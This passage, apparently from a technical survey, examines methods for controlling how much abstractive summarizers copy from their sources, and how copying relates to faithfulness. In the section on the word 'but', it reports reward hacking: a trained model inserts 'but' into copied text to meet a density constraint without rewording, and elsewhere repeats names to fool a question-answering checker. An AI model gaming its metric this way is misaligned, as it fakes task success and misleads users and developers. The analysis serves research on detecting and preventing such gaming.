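| Best abstract | 45.9 | 40.9 | 24.1 | 19.1 |

The pure extract lost 3.8 points of ROUGE-1 and the best abstract lost 5.0. On ROUGE-2 they lost 4.5 and 5.0 points, about 21% of the starting score for both models. The copying model therefore has a real advantage on ROUGE-1 but a doubtful one on ROUGE-2, and the more abstractive model still scored higher on the new collection. Both collections are English news. A larger change, such as from news to contracts, might favour copying more strongly, but this experiment did not test one.

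### More copying without more truth

Song and colleagues' human evaluation did not support their claim that more copying is the best way to preserve meaning. For 200 Gigaword sentences, five crowd workers rated each headline from 1 to 5 on truthfulness (preserving the meaning of the source), grammar and informativeness. The best abstract, from the natural mix, scored 2.865 on truthfulness, compared with 2.785 for the pure extract. The abstract also scored higher on grammar, by 2.855 to 2.817, and the two were level on informativeness.

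The gap of 0.08 would be less than two standard errors if single ratings had a standard deviation of about 1, so these scores do not establish that the extract is less truthful. But if copying were enough to keep a summary truthful, the one with 99% of its words copied should have scored visibly higher than the one with 81%.

One of the paper's examples shows that a headline can be false even when every word in it comes from the source. In the source, a panel of experts predicts that German economic growth will grind to a halt next year. The pure extract is "german experts to grind to halt next year", which wrongly describes the experts, rather than growth, as grinding to a halt. The best abstract is "experts say german growth will grind to a halt next year", which is correct.

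By the formulas for coverage and density, the false headline has a coverage of 1.0 and a density of 2.0. The correct, "abstract" headline has a lower coverage of 10/11, or 0.91, because "say" is new, but a higher density of 6.0, because it copies eight words of the source in one unbroken run. In this case, the unbroken run protects the meaning by keeping the subject attached to its verb, which the share of copied words does not measure.

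Copying larger units is safer but can still introduce errors. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people check 1,600 summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles by 16 systems that extract whole sentences or clauses. They found a problem in 30.3% of the summaries. Most of these problems were ambiguities, such as a pronoun whose referent had been left out. Only 3.9% of the summaries had a pronoun or similar expression pointing to the wrong thing, and 1.1% had a false connection between two pieces. One such summary joins "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", although the climbers died trying to reach the summit of Mount Everest.

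All such errors arise where two extracts meet. Taking an article's first three sentences, which leaves the text unbroken, caused the fewest problems of the 16 methods. An extract assembled from single words has a join at almost every word. The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained on human preferences could likewise be accurate by copying because they copied whole sentences. Before that training, the same model used the most new wording of all those tested and was accurate only 20% of the time.

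The human headlines scored 2.778 for truthfulness, slightly below the pure extract. The journalists had read the whole story, while the model and the crowd workers saw only one sentence, which helps explain the low score. In *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020) asked three people to judge 1,000 Gigaword pairs. A majority found that the first sentence supported the headline in only 70.3% of them. With the full article, the figure was 92.8%.

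As with XSum, such headlines teach a model to add unsupported facts. Training only on seen words blocks many of these additions, since an invented name is usually unseen, but it also blocks fair paraphrases like "slow". Matsumaru and colleagues instead used an automatic classifier to remove the unsupported pairs, and replaced their headlines with machine-written ones. The share of truthful headlines rose from 77% to 85%, while the share of headline words found in the source rose only from 75% to 80%. One person judged 109 headlines from each model, so the size of the gain in truthfulness is uncertain. Still, choosing better examples looks like a more direct way to get truthful headlines than choosing words by whether they occur in the source.

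### One trained model for each level

In this method, training sets the copy rate. Each of the four mixes required its own model, and each model took six passes over the data, at about five hours a pass on one graphics processor. The developer decides which copy levels are available. A user can at most choose one of the finished models, which then applies the same tendency to every sentence, so the method is still some way from conditioning on a target. Dreyer and colleagues say an advantage of their decoding constraint is that it requires no retraining.

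Goyal and colleagues later also chose which summary words count in the loss, but by difficulty. After 3,000 ordinary training steps, they ignore the easiest words, those with a loss below the 20th percentile. These are mostly continuations of copied phrases. The summaries then came close to the human level of abstractiveness on CNN/Daily Mail, which ordinary training had failed to reach. Ignoring the hardest words instead reduced factual errors on XSum, according to an automatic checker, without making the summaries more extractive. The percentile gives finer control than dividing words into seen and unseen, but the developer still has to set it before training ends.

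Long and colleagues trained a newer model, Llama-3-8B, to prefer copying by using pairs of answers in which the preferred one copied more from the supplied passage. With 365 training examples, the model answered 92.8% of questions correctly on FaithEval, a test whose passages contradict what models have learned elsewhere. The best competing method used 18,000 examples and reached 80.2%. The trained model copies heavily whether or not the task calls for it.

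Other work did remove the need for a separate model at each level. Goyal, Rajani and colleagues (2021), in *HYDRASUM*, gave BART two decoders that share their lower layers. The two drifted apart during ordinary training, and on CNN articles and Newsroom one came to copy much more than the other. A user sets a weight g between 0 and 1, and the model computes the probability of the next word as

P = (1 − g) × P(first decoder) + g × P(second decoder)

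On CNN articles, the two-word copy rate was 64% for one decoder and 82% for the other. Mixing them with a weight g gives levels in between without retraining. The range depends on the training data. On XSum, where the human summaries vary little in how much they copy, both decoders had a rate of 23%, so g could not control copying. The decoders also differ in other ways, such as length. On CNN articles, the one that copies more writes 59 words on average, compared with 46 for the other. Because g does not set the copy rate directly, a user who wants a rate of 75% has to find the right setting by trial.

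Control tokens let the user choose the level of copying from a few ranges, while prompts to a general language model let the user specify a number. *Adaptive Planning for Multi-Attribute Controllable Summarization with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) uses one prompt to request a stated share of words copied verbatim from the article, and a second to repeat the request if the summary misses that share.

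## Control tokens backed by a constraint in reinforcement learning

A control token is a special symbol added to the input to request a particular kind of summary, such as a short or long one. In training, a program gives each document the token that matches its human-written summary, so the model learns which kind of summary goes with each token. The user then picks the token, so a single model can offer several levels of copying, whereas Song and colleagues had to train a separate model for each level.

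### Tokens for length, names and house style

Fan, Grangier and Auli (2017), in *Controllable Abstractive Summarization*, used control tokens for news summaries. They sorted the human summaries in CNN/Daily Mail into ten length ranges, with about the same number of summaries in each, and gave each range a token. They used other tokens to specify a person or place to mention, or the style of one of the two news sources, but had no token for copying.

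The length tokens worked well. Average summary length rose with the range requested. The name tokens were less reliable. When Fan and colleagues requested a name from the first three sentences of an article, the summary included it 61% of the time, compared with 15% for a model without tokens. For names from anywhere in the article, the rate was 34%, compared with 8%. The model had difficulty with names that human summaries were unlikely to mention, such as minor figures late in the article.

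The style tokens had the least effect, perhaps because CNN and the Daily Mail write similar highlights. Fan and colleagues expected them to have a larger effect in a collection with more varied styles. In Newsroom, where publishers differ widely in how much they copy, a publisher token could control copying indirectly. But a user who chose a token to control copying would also get that publisher's usual length and tone.

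Tokens also helped when no user set them. Fan and colleagues fixed the length and style tokens at the values that gave the best ROUGE on held-out articles and requested a random name from the opening sentences. On the original CNN/Daily Mail text, ROUGE-1 rose from 38.23 to 39.75. They suggest that a model given the length can put more of its capacity into the text. A developer can therefore offer a control with a sensible default. *CTRLsum* (2020) later let users enter keywords as control tokens, which steer what a summary covers but not how much of it is copied.

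### Three ranges of density

Chan, Wang and King (2021), in *Controllable Summarization with Constrained Markov Decision Process*, added tokens for copying. They measured it by density, which rises with the square of each copied run, and divided the scale into three bins:

| Bin | Density | Share of human summaries, Newsroom-b | Share of human summaries, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| High copying | above 3.3 | 33.9% | 37.9% |
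| Medium copying | above 1.3, up to 3.3 | 37.5% | 57.6% |
| Low copying | 1.3 or less | 28.5% | 4.6% |

Newsroom-b is a subset of Newsroom that Chan and colleagues chose because it is spread more evenly over the bins. It contains about 297,000 training articles from the Washington Post, the Guardian and the New York Times.

The bins are so wide that the average density of BART's CNN/Daily Mail summaries falls in the high-copying bin both with and without the milder Amazon penalty. A user therefore could not use these tokens to choose between those two levels of copying.

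The low-copying bin is also stricter for short summaries. According to Grusky and colleagues, the average Newsroom summary has about 27 words. At that length, a density of 1.3 allows the squared lengths of the copied runs to total 35, so a single run of six words (6² = 36) exceeds the limit. The average CNN/Daily Mail summary has 66 words, which raises the limit to about 86 and allows a run of nine. A user therefore cannot use the low-copying token to get a short summary that contains one long exact quotation, even if the rest is newly worded.

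### The constraint and its multiplier

With control tokens alone, the model learns to predict each word of a human summary from the words before it, but its own summaries are never checked against the requested bin. Chan and colleagues added this check in a second stage of training by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole summaries and a program scores them.

The score has two parts. The reward r is the similarity in meaning between the model's summary and the human one, as measured by BERTScore, which compares the words' representations inside the language model BERT. The cost c is the distance between the bin requested and the bin in which the summary lands:

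c = |bin obtained − bin requested| / 3

The cost is 0 for a summary in the right bin, 1/3 for a neighbouring bin and 2/3 for the opposite end of the scale. Chan and colleagues then state the goal as a constrained problem:

Maximise the average of r, subject to: the average of c is at most α

They set the limit α to zero. Since c is never negative, its average can be zero only if every summary falls in the requested bin. Another constraint of the same form forbids the model from repeating three-word sequences.

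Training cannot enforce such a limit directly, so Chan and colleagues use a standard relaxation, which puts a price λ on breaking it:

Minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over models of: average r − λ × (average c − α)

For a given penalty weight λ, the inner maximum is the best score any model can reach. If λ is small, a model can score higher by ignoring the requested level of copying, because the extra copying adds more reward than the penalty subtracts. Raising λ removes this advantage, so the outer minimisation searches for a value at which breaking the limit no longer raises the score.

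In practice, the program alternates between two updates:

1. The model writes a summary by random sampling, and another by choosing the most probable word at each step. The program computes r − λc for the sampled summary and subtracts the reward of the other one. If the result is positive, it makes the sampled summary more probable, and if negative, less probable.
2. The program changes λ by a small step in proportion to c − α.

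For example, suppose the user requests low copying but the sampled summary falls in the high-copying bin, so that c = 2/3. Take invented rewards of 0.30 for this summary and 0.28 for the comparison summary. Chan and colleagues start λ at 0.01, which gives 0.30 − 0.007 − 0.28 = 0.013. This is positive, so training reinforces the copied summary despite the request. Once λ has grown to 0.4, the result is 0.30 − 0.267 − 0.28 = −0.247, and training discourages the summary. If the user had requested high copying, c would have been zero and the summary would have kept its full reward at any λ, whereas a uniform copy penalty would have lowered its reward under either request.

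Because α is zero, λ can only rise. Each violation raises it, and a summary in the right bin leaves it unchanged. Its final value is

λ = 0.01 + (step size) × (sum of all costs during training)

so it depends on the step size and on when the developer stops training. Chan and colleagues observed this steady rise when they applied the method to length. With a limit above zero, λ could also fall again whenever the average cost dropped below the limit.

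The constraint applies only during training, so it does not guarantee that the finished model will write a summary in the requested bin. A developer who needs that guarantee has to measure each summary and reject any in the wrong bin.

### Compliance on Newsroom-b

Chan and colleagues tested two models, the pointer-generator network and DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2. They requested each bin in turn for the whole test set and measured *compliance*, the share of summaries that landed in the requested bin. For DistilGPT2, they also tried ordinary reinforcement learning with the same distance cost at a fixed, hand-tuned weight.

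| Model and training | High copying | Medium copying | Low copying | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues' model, tokens only | 99.4% | 6.4% | 24.3% | 130 |
| Pointer-generator, tokens only | 99.4% | 8.5% | 26.0% | 134 |
| Pointer-generator, learned multiplier | 99.7% | 97.7% | 98.9% | 296 |
| DistilGPT2, tokens only | 99.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 100 |
| DistilGPT2, fixed weight | 99.8% | 72.4% | 81.0% | 253 |
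| DistilGPT2, learned multiplier | 99.7% | 72.5% | 87.1% | 259 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, is the sum of the three compliance rates. If the token has no effect, the model writes the same summary for all three requests. That summary falls in exactly one bin, so it satisfies exactly one request, and the sum is 100. Perfect control would give 300. The 99% for high copying is therefore not evidence of control, because a model that always copies heavily would score as well without using the token.

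With tokens alone, DistilGPT2 scored almost exactly 100. The token changed its text, since similarity to the human summaries fell from 27.9 for high-copying requests to 22.3 for low-copying ones. But nearly every summary landed in the high-copying bin, while only 34% of the human summaries in the training data belong there. Goyal and colleagues found that summarizers learn to copy first and that decoding favours copied text, which probably explains much of the difference.

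Tokens alone controlled length far better than density. When Chan and colleagues requested the length range of the human summary on CNN/Daily Mail, DistilGPT2 produced a summary in that range 51% of the time and the pointer-generator 74%, compared with about 10% for random guessing among the ten ranges. A model can track length from the words it has written so far, but to track density it has to compare those words with the whole article. The density token may also add little in supervised training, because the opening words of a human summary already show whether its writer was copying.

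Adding the distance cost mattered much more than how its weight was found. For DistilGPT2, the fixed weight raised the sum by 153 points and the learned multiplier by 159, so the fixed weight achieved 96% of the gain. The two are level for medium copying, and the learned multiplier is 6 points ahead for low copying. Chan and colleagues call the two methods similar in performance and recommend the learned multiplier because it has fewer settings to tune. The fixed-weight version needed three weights, for distance, repetition and a further cost described below, and the best weight for distance was 0.4 on Newsroom-b but 0.3 on CNN/Daily Mail. However, the learned multiplier depends on its step size and on the length of training.

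Neither version fully isolates the effect of the distance cost, since both also reward similarity to the human summary. If the level requested in training matches the human summary's bin, the similarity reward alone slightly favours that level. Chan and colleagues do not report a run with the similarity reward but without the distance cost.

Even with a fixed weight, the distance penalty can push copying up or down depending on the requested level, whereas a uniform copy penalty only pushes it down. A developer with an existing reinforcement learning setup could therefore get most of the benefit by adding one term to the reward.

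### When the training data lack examples

Control was much weaker on CNN/Daily Mail, where few human summaries belong in the low-copying bin.

| Model and training | High copying | Medium copying | Low copying | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator, tokens only | 99.9% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 101 |
| Pointer-generator, learned multiplier | 100.0% | 75.1% | 48.6% | 224 |
| DistilGPT2, tokens only | 99.9% | 1.9% | 0.01% | 102 |
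| DistilGPT2, fixed weight | 99.8% | 55.7% | 2.1% | 158 |
| DistilGPT2, learned multiplier | 99.6% | 62.6% | 1.9% | 164 |

Chan and colleagues attribute the low rates in the low-copying column to a lack of examples. About 13,000 human summaries (4.6%) fall in that bin, compared with about 85,000 in Newsroom-b. Fan and colleagues had the same difficulty earlier with names that human summaries rarely mention.

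Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, because the pointer-generator reached 48.6% on the same data. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes writes, and before this stage DistilGPT2 satisfied a low-copying request about once in 10,000 articles. In discussing length, Chan and colleagues also suggest that a model with extensive pretraining is harder to adapt to a specific bin. They kept the bottom four layers of DistilGPT2 fixed during this stage, which may have limited the model further.

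The pointer-generator complied better, but this reduced its similarity to the human summaries, from 41.8 for high-copying requests to 34.2 for low-copying ones. DistilGPT2's similarity fell only slightly, from 43.2 to 42.0, presumably because its summaries were still mostly copied.

The token may still have an effect when a summary misses the requested level by this measure. Chan and colleagues took the three summaries that a model had written of the same article, one for each request, and had three postgraduate students rank them by abstractiveness. They averaged the rankings over 100 articles from each collection.

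| | Full order as requested | High and low copying in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 17% | 50% |
| Pointer-generator, CNN/Daily Mail | 66% | 94% |
| DistilGPT2, CNN/Daily Mail | 66% | 92% |
| Pointer-generator, Newsroom-b | 84% | 96% |
| DistilGPT2, Newsroom-b | 86% | 98% |

On CNN/Daily Mail, judges could tell DistilGPT2's low-copying summary from its high-copying one 92% of the time, although only 1.9% of the low-copying summaries met the density limit. The model had learned to copy less on request, but not how much less. That is enough for a user who wants less copying than in the last summary, but not for one who must stay below a fixed limit.

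Developers can choose the levels they request during training instead of taking them from the human summaries. In *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer (2023) trained a model to write at a requested reading level, and they drew the requested levels at random during reinforcement learning so that the model trained on rare levels as often as common ones. Random requests could also help with low copying on CNN/Daily Mail, but they would conflict with Chan and colleagues' reward, which compares each summary with a human one that usually copies more than the request allows. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this conflict by rewarding only the match to the requested level and relying on the earlier supervised training for text quality.

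### The word "but"

After Chan and colleagues introduced the distance cost, the model often inserted "but" into a copied fragment, even where the article contained no contrast. The extra word splits one long fragment into two shorter ones, which lowers density sharply.

A 20-word summary with ten new words and one copied run of ten, "the minister resigned on Monday after a vote in parliament", has a density of 10²/20 = 5, which puts it in the high-copying bin. Inserting "but" after "Monday" splits the copied run into two runs of five and lengthens the summary to 21 words. Its density falls to (5² + 5²)/21, or about 2.4, which moves it to the medium bin. All ten copied words are still there in the same order, and the only new content is a false hint that the vote should have prevented the resignation.

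Further insertions bring the summary all the way to the low-copying bin:

| Insertions of "but" | Copied runs | Words in summary | Density | Bin | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 5.0 | High copying | 0.50 |
| 1 | 5, 5 | 21 | 2.4 | Medium copying | 0.48 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 3 | 22 | 1.5 | Medium copying | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 23 | 1.1 | Low copying | 0.43 |

If the article contains the word "but", Grusky and colleagues' matching program counts each inserted "but" as a one-word copied fragment. This raises the densities only slightly (the last to about 1.3, still just inside the low-copying bin) and does not change any of the bins.

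This is a clear case of reward hacking. The user wanted new wording, but the constraint measured only density, so the model learned an edit that lowered density without rewording anything. The edit loses little reward, because inserting one common word hardly changes the similarity to the human summary. Kryściński and colleagues had raised their novelty score in much the same way, but they inserted the random words themselves.

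Chan and colleagues had no reliable way to detect a misplaced conjunction, so they added a cruder constraint. Its cost is 1 if the model's summary contains "but" and the human summary does not, and 0 otherwise, and the limit is again zero. This also penalises a summary that correctly uses "but" for a contrast that the human writer left out or phrased differently. It does not penalise other fillers, such as "and", "also" or an unnecessary adjective. Chan and colleagues note that developers can add similar constraints for other connecting words if a model starts to misuse them.

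Chan and colleagues needed a similar fix when they trained models to write about a requested person or place. An automatic question-answering program checked whether the summary contained the key facts about the name. The model began to repeat the name within a sentence, which made the program more likely to pick it as the answer, so they added a constraint against repeated names.

The compliance figures come from models with the constraint on "but". Chan and colleagues do not report how often the word appeared before or after the constraint, or whether other fillers replaced it. The judges' rankings offer some reassurance, since the judges could usually see the requested order themselves.

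Conditioning on a target limits this problem but neither causes nor solves it. A uniform penalty on density rewards the same trick in every summary, whereas a target rewards it only when the user requests less copying than the model would do by itself. When the user requests high copying, breaking up a quotation earns no reward, so the target helps preserve the copying they asked for.

### Choosing a better measure of distance

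The bins strengthened the incentive for this exploit. The cost is the same at a density of 3.4 as at 15, but it drops by a third once the density falls below 3.3. A model can therefore lower its cost with edits that move the summary just across a boundary, while further rewording within the new bin has no effect on the cost.

Ribeiro and colleagues used a smooth reward. They measured reading level with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which gives higher scores to texts with shorter words and sentences, and put the requested score directly into the instruction. The reward was

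R = exp(−(score obtained − score requested)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 10

The reward is 1 for a summary at the requested score, 0.61 for one that is 10 points off and 0.14 for one that is 20 points off. On CNN/Daily Mail articles, the average distance from the requested score was 15.1 points after supervised training alone and 11.8 after reinforcement learning. Replacing reinforcement learning with a slower decoding method reduced it to 4.5. At each step, this method drafts the next 20 tokens and favours words whose drafts come closest to the target. *Generating Multiple-Length Summaries via Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization* (2022) likewise puts the requested length at the start of the input and rewards summaries that match it, and it needs no human-written summaries.

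The same formula would work for copying, with density in place of the reading score, and the user could request any number instead of one of three bins. But if the requested density is 2.4, the model could still earn the full reward by inserting "but" to split the ten-word run in half. This weakness comes from density itself, which treats a run with one word inserted as two unrelated fragments.

This edit has less effect on other measures. Coverage hardly changes, as the table of insertions shows, and the longest common subsequence, which allows gaps, still contains all ten words. A developer could include one of these measures in the cost alongside density, since coverage alone does not measure how long the copied runs are.

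A second measure is also useful as a check if the developer keeps it out of training. Ribeiro and colleagues trained on the Flesch formula but also reported two others. Reinforcement learning strengthened the correlation between the requested level and the Flesch score from 0.62 to 0.74, and the correlation with the Coleman–Liau index, which uses word length in letters, from 0.58 to 0.72 (ignoring the sign). The correlation with the Gunning fog index, which counts long sentences and complex words, rose only from 0.40 to 0.42. Training on one formula therefore improved some aspects of readability more than others, which the Flesch score alone would not have shown. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, a large drop in density with almost no drop in coverage would have revealed the inserted words.

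### Faithfulness by requested bin

Chan and colleagues also asked judges to rate the summaries of 100 Newsroom-b articles, again with three judges for each. A summary counted as faithful if at least two of the three found it consistent with the article. The judges also rated relevance, or how well the summary kept the main information, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Request | Pointer-generator: faithful | Relevance | DistilGPT2: faithful | Relevance |
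|---|---|---|---|---|
| High copying | 98% | 3.43 | 96% | 3.34 |
| Medium copying | 58% | 2.34 | 66% | 3.14 |
| Low copying | 52% | 2.00 | 66% | 2.99 |

Faithfulness fell by 30 points or more when the request changed from high copying to medium or low. With 100 summaries per cell, that drop is far beyond sampling error, but the differences between medium and low copying are not. Fluency fell only slightly, from about 4.8 to between 4.5 and 4.6 out of 5, so readers would get little warning from the style that a summary was unfaithful.

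In one example, the source article reports that Manchester United have agreed a ten-year contract, worth at least £750m, for Adidas to make the club's kit. DistilGPT2's high-copying summary is correct and almost identical to the human one. The medium-copying summary is garbled and calls the contract a "club record signing", a phrase that football reports normally use for players. The low-copying summary is fluent but wrongly says the club still hopes to secure the deal.

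The same trained model wrote all three summaries, so the request caused the difference, not reinforcement learning in general. Both models are small and old by current standards, and a stronger one would probably lose less accuracy. But the reward measures similarity to the human summary and the cost measures density, so nothing in the training objective checks the summary's accuracy against the article.

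Compliance alone is therefore a poor measure of success. The pointer-generator complied with almost every request on Newsroom-b, yet its low-copying summaries had the lowest relevance and faithfulness in the table. DistilGPT2 complied less often but wrote better summaries. When asked for low copying, it complied 87% of the time and 66% of its summaries were faithful, so between 53% and 66% were both compliant and faithful. For the pointer-generator, the share was about half.

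A uniform penalty strong enough to cause such errors would cause them for every user, including those who wanted quotations. With a target, the errors mainly affect users who request less copying, while those who request high copying get summaries that are almost always faithful. This is an improvement, but a user who picks the low-copying token for its fresh wording may not know that it also makes errors much more likely.

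The constrained method offers a possible remedy, which Chan and colleagues did not test for copying. A developer could add a cost for unsupported sentences, with its own limit and multiplier. Pham and colleagues found that automatic checkers judge copied sentences to be supported more often than sentences a model writes itself, so this cost would push the model back towards copying. The distance cost would counter this by penalising any summary outside the requested bin. The model would then have to become more accurate at the requested level of copying. If it could not, both multipliers would keep rising for as long as training continued.

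## Choosing the extractiveness separately for each document

To protect users from the errors that come with low copying, a system could write several summaries of each document, check them, and choose how much to copy for that document. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2022) built such a system in *Faithful or Extractive?*. They first measured how much accuracy a summarizer gains from copying alone.

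They used the headline collection Gigaword, as Song and colleagues did, and WikiHow, which pairs how-to paragraphs with one-sentence summaries. They avoided CNN/Daily Mail because its human summaries copy so much, and XSum because almost 77% of its human summaries contain unsupported content.

### Four models and a curve

Ladhak and colleagues sorted the Gigaword training headlines by coverage, cut the list into four parts of 0.9 to 1 million headlines, and trained a separate copy of BART on each. They also trained a baseline model on all the headlines. All five models wrote headlines for the same 200 articles. Three crowd workers judged whether each headline was faithful, and a model's score is the percentage of "faithful" votes.

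| Training headlines | Coverage of the model's headlines | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Most abstractive quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most extractive quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All headlines (baseline) | 76.1% | 83.3% |

The first four rows form a curve of faithfulness against extractiveness. Adding 10 points of coverage raises faithfulness by about 7 points at the abstractive end but only about 2 at the extractive end. Even the most extractive model received "unfaithful" votes 11% of the time, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that summaries made entirely of extracts can still mislead.

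Copying is probably not the only cause of the rise, because the more abstractive training headlines probably also contained more unsupported facts. The Amazon curve avoids this problem because it was measured on finished models.

### Effective faithfulness

If a new method makes summaries both more faithful and more extractive, a developer needs to know whether it did anything beyond copying more. Ladhak and colleagues therefore compare each system with the curve:

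Effective faithfulness = (the system's faithfulness) − (the curve's faithfulness at the same coverage)

The baseline has a coverage of 76.1%. Linear interpolation between the two nearest points on the curve gives a faithfulness of 87.1% at that coverage. The baseline's faithfulness is 83.3%, so its effective faithfulness is 83.3 − 87.1 = −3.8 points. The model trained on the third quarter is more faithful than the baseline even though it copies slightly less.

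Ladhak and colleagues applied this test to two earlier methods for reducing errors. Loss truncation, by Kang and Hashimoto, drops the training examples that the model predicts worst, which often contain unsupported facts. Goyal and Durrett's method uses a detector that checks whether the source supports each dependency arc, a grammatical link between two words in the summary. The summarizer then learns only from the words that pass.

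On Gigaword, loss truncation raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2% and coverage from 76.1% to 79.6%, but it ended up 0.6 points below the curve. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of its improvement came from extra copying. Their curve does not quite support this, because the increase in coverage accounts for only about 0.6 points of the faithfulness gain. A safer conclusion is that loss truncation did no better than training on more extractive headlines. Training on supported dependency arcs also failed to beat the curve on Gigaword but did beat it on WikiHow, so extra copying cannot explain all of that method's benefit.

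The comparison holds coverage constant but not density, so a method could gain effective faithfulness by copying the same number of words in longer runs. One such run kept the meaning intact in Song and colleagues' headline about German growth. Comparing systems at equal coverage and equal density would show whether a gain came from longer runs.

### What an oracle could achieve

An oracle is a selection rule that uses information a real system would not have. Ladhak and colleagues' oracles used the crowd workers' votes to choose among the headlines for each article. Their results show how much a perfect error detector might achieve.

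The simplest one keeps the baseline's headline if at least two of the three workers accepted it, and otherwise takes a more extractive one. This raised faithfulness on Gigaword to 89.6%, with a coverage of 77.7%, 1.6 points above the baseline. The model trained on the most extractive quarter reached about the same faithfulness, 89.2%, but it copied more in every headline, which put its coverage at 86.9%, 10.8 points above the baseline.

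For each document, another oracle picks the most faithful headline from the four quartile models, preferring the most abstractive when several are equally faithful. Its choices were 98.0% faithful at a coverage of 63.6%, almost 17 points above the 81.1% that the curve gives at the same coverage. The right level of copying evidently varies between documents, since the most abstractive model writes a faithful headline for some articles, while others need a more extractive model.

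The 98% is too optimistic, however, because it is based on the same votes that were used to choose the headlines. Suppose every headline were faithful and each worker, judging independently, accepted a faithful headline 90% of the time. A new panel would then give any selection a score of 90%. But all three workers would accept a given headline 73% of the time (0.9³), so at least one of the four headlines would get three votes for more than 99% of articles. The oracle would pick that headline and score almost 100%. The real ceiling is therefore probably below 98%, though we can't tell from the votes by how much.

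### The learned selector

A real system has to predict the votes. Ladhak and colleagues started with FactCC, a classifier that detects unsupported summaries, and trained it further on the crowd's judgements of the quartile models' headlines. They used ten-fold cross-validation, so the classifier never learned from the articles on which they tested it. The selector then works in three steps:

1. The four quartile models each write a headline.
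2. The classifier gives each headline a faithfulness score.
3. The selector takes the most abstractive headline whose score is above a threshold.

The threshold determines how cautious the selector is. Ladhak and colleagues set it either by the classifier's ROC curve, a standard way to balance missed errors against false alarms, or by the score

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Here P is the share of accepted headlines that are faithful, and R is the share of faithful headlines that the classifier accepts. A small β puts more weight on P, which makes the selector stricter.

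The last two columns of this table for Gigaword come from straight-line interpolation between the four points of the curve.

| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at that coverage | Effective faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Selector, β = 0.5 | 54.8% | 76.8% | 75.2% | +1.6 |
| Selector, ROC threshold | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |
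| Selector, β = 0.2 | 68.4% | 86.0% | 83.8% | +2.2 |
| Selector, β = 0.1 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 87.9% | +0.1 |
| Oracle | 63.6% | 98.0% | 81.1% | +16.9 |

With the ROC threshold, the selector was about as faithful as the baseline (84.2% against 83.3%) and its coverage was 11.5 points lower, a useful gain for a developer who wants less copying. The selector's lead over the curve is less certain, because with 200 articles each faithfulness score has a standard error of roughly two points. The lead is positive at every threshold in the table, but these results are not independent evidence because they share the same articles and judgements.

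The selector achieved about 2.5 of the oracle's 17 points at nearly the same coverage. Both chose from the same four headlines, so headline generation cannot explain the difference. Some of it comes from the oracle's inflated score, and the rest arises because the selector does not know which headlines contain errors. A developer who wants abstractive and faithful headlines would therefore gain more from a better error detector than from a fifth level of copying.

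Missed errors are especially harmful under this rule, because the selector gives priority to the most abstractive headlines, which have the most errors. Of 100 headlines from the most abstractive model, about 72 are faithful and 28 are not. A detector that accepts 90% of the faithful ones and misses half of the errors would let through 65 faithful headlines and 14 unfaithful ones, so 18% of the accepted headlines would be unfaithful, compared with 17% for the baseline.

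Ladhak and colleagues also found that existing detectors did not transfer well to their collections without further training, so a developer who moves from news to contracts would probably have to collect new human judgements. The method also needs human summaries that vary in how much they copy, because otherwise the four models would write similar summaries. A single model conditioned on a target could supply the candidates instead, if it follows its targets well enough.

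The WikiHow results support the same conclusion once a probable misprint is corrected. The paper's table of quartile models gives the baseline a coverage of 88.28% and a faithfulness of 82.52%, but its table of oracles reverses these numbers. The oracle table is almost certainly right, and the quartile table probably has the columns reversed for the quartile models as well. If the quartile models' columns were correct as printed, loss truncation would beat the WikiHow curve by about 12 points, contrary to the paper's conclusion. With the columns swapped, loss truncation falls about one point below the curve. On WikiHow, the selector with the ROC threshold had a coverage of 78.7% and a faithfulness of 87.8%, compared with 82.8% and 86.9% for the baseline.

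### Teaching a model that copied text is better

Since copying and faithfulness rise together, a developer might skip the detector and train a model to associate copied text with good summaries and new wording with bad ones. In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested a similar approach on long scientific and clinical documents.

Their method, calibration, is an extra round of training after a summarizer has been trained on human summaries. For each document, it uses two good summaries and two bad ones, and pushes the model's internal representations of the two kinds apart. The good summaries were the human reference and GPT-3's paraphrases of it. The bad ones were copies of the reference in which a program had replaced phrases, names or numbers. Adams and colleagues prepared 66 candidates for each document and compared nine strategies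 for choosing four of them. One strategy was to choose the good summaries with the highest density and the bad ones with the lowest.

The table shows the change in a combined automatic faithfulness score, in standard deviations from its level before calibration.

| Choice of training summaries | Clinical | Chemical | Biomedical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in extractiveness | 0.278 | 0.046 | 0.067 | 0.131 |
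| Random | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.128 |
| Bad summaries that the model finds likely | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.179 |
| Average of all nine strategies | 0.237 | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.133 |

On average, a large gap in extractiveness worked no better than a random choice. It did better than average on the clinical documents and worse on the other two collections. This is surprising because summaries that copied more tended to get higher automatic scores. Each of the three scores in the combined measure rose with density in all three collections, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.78.

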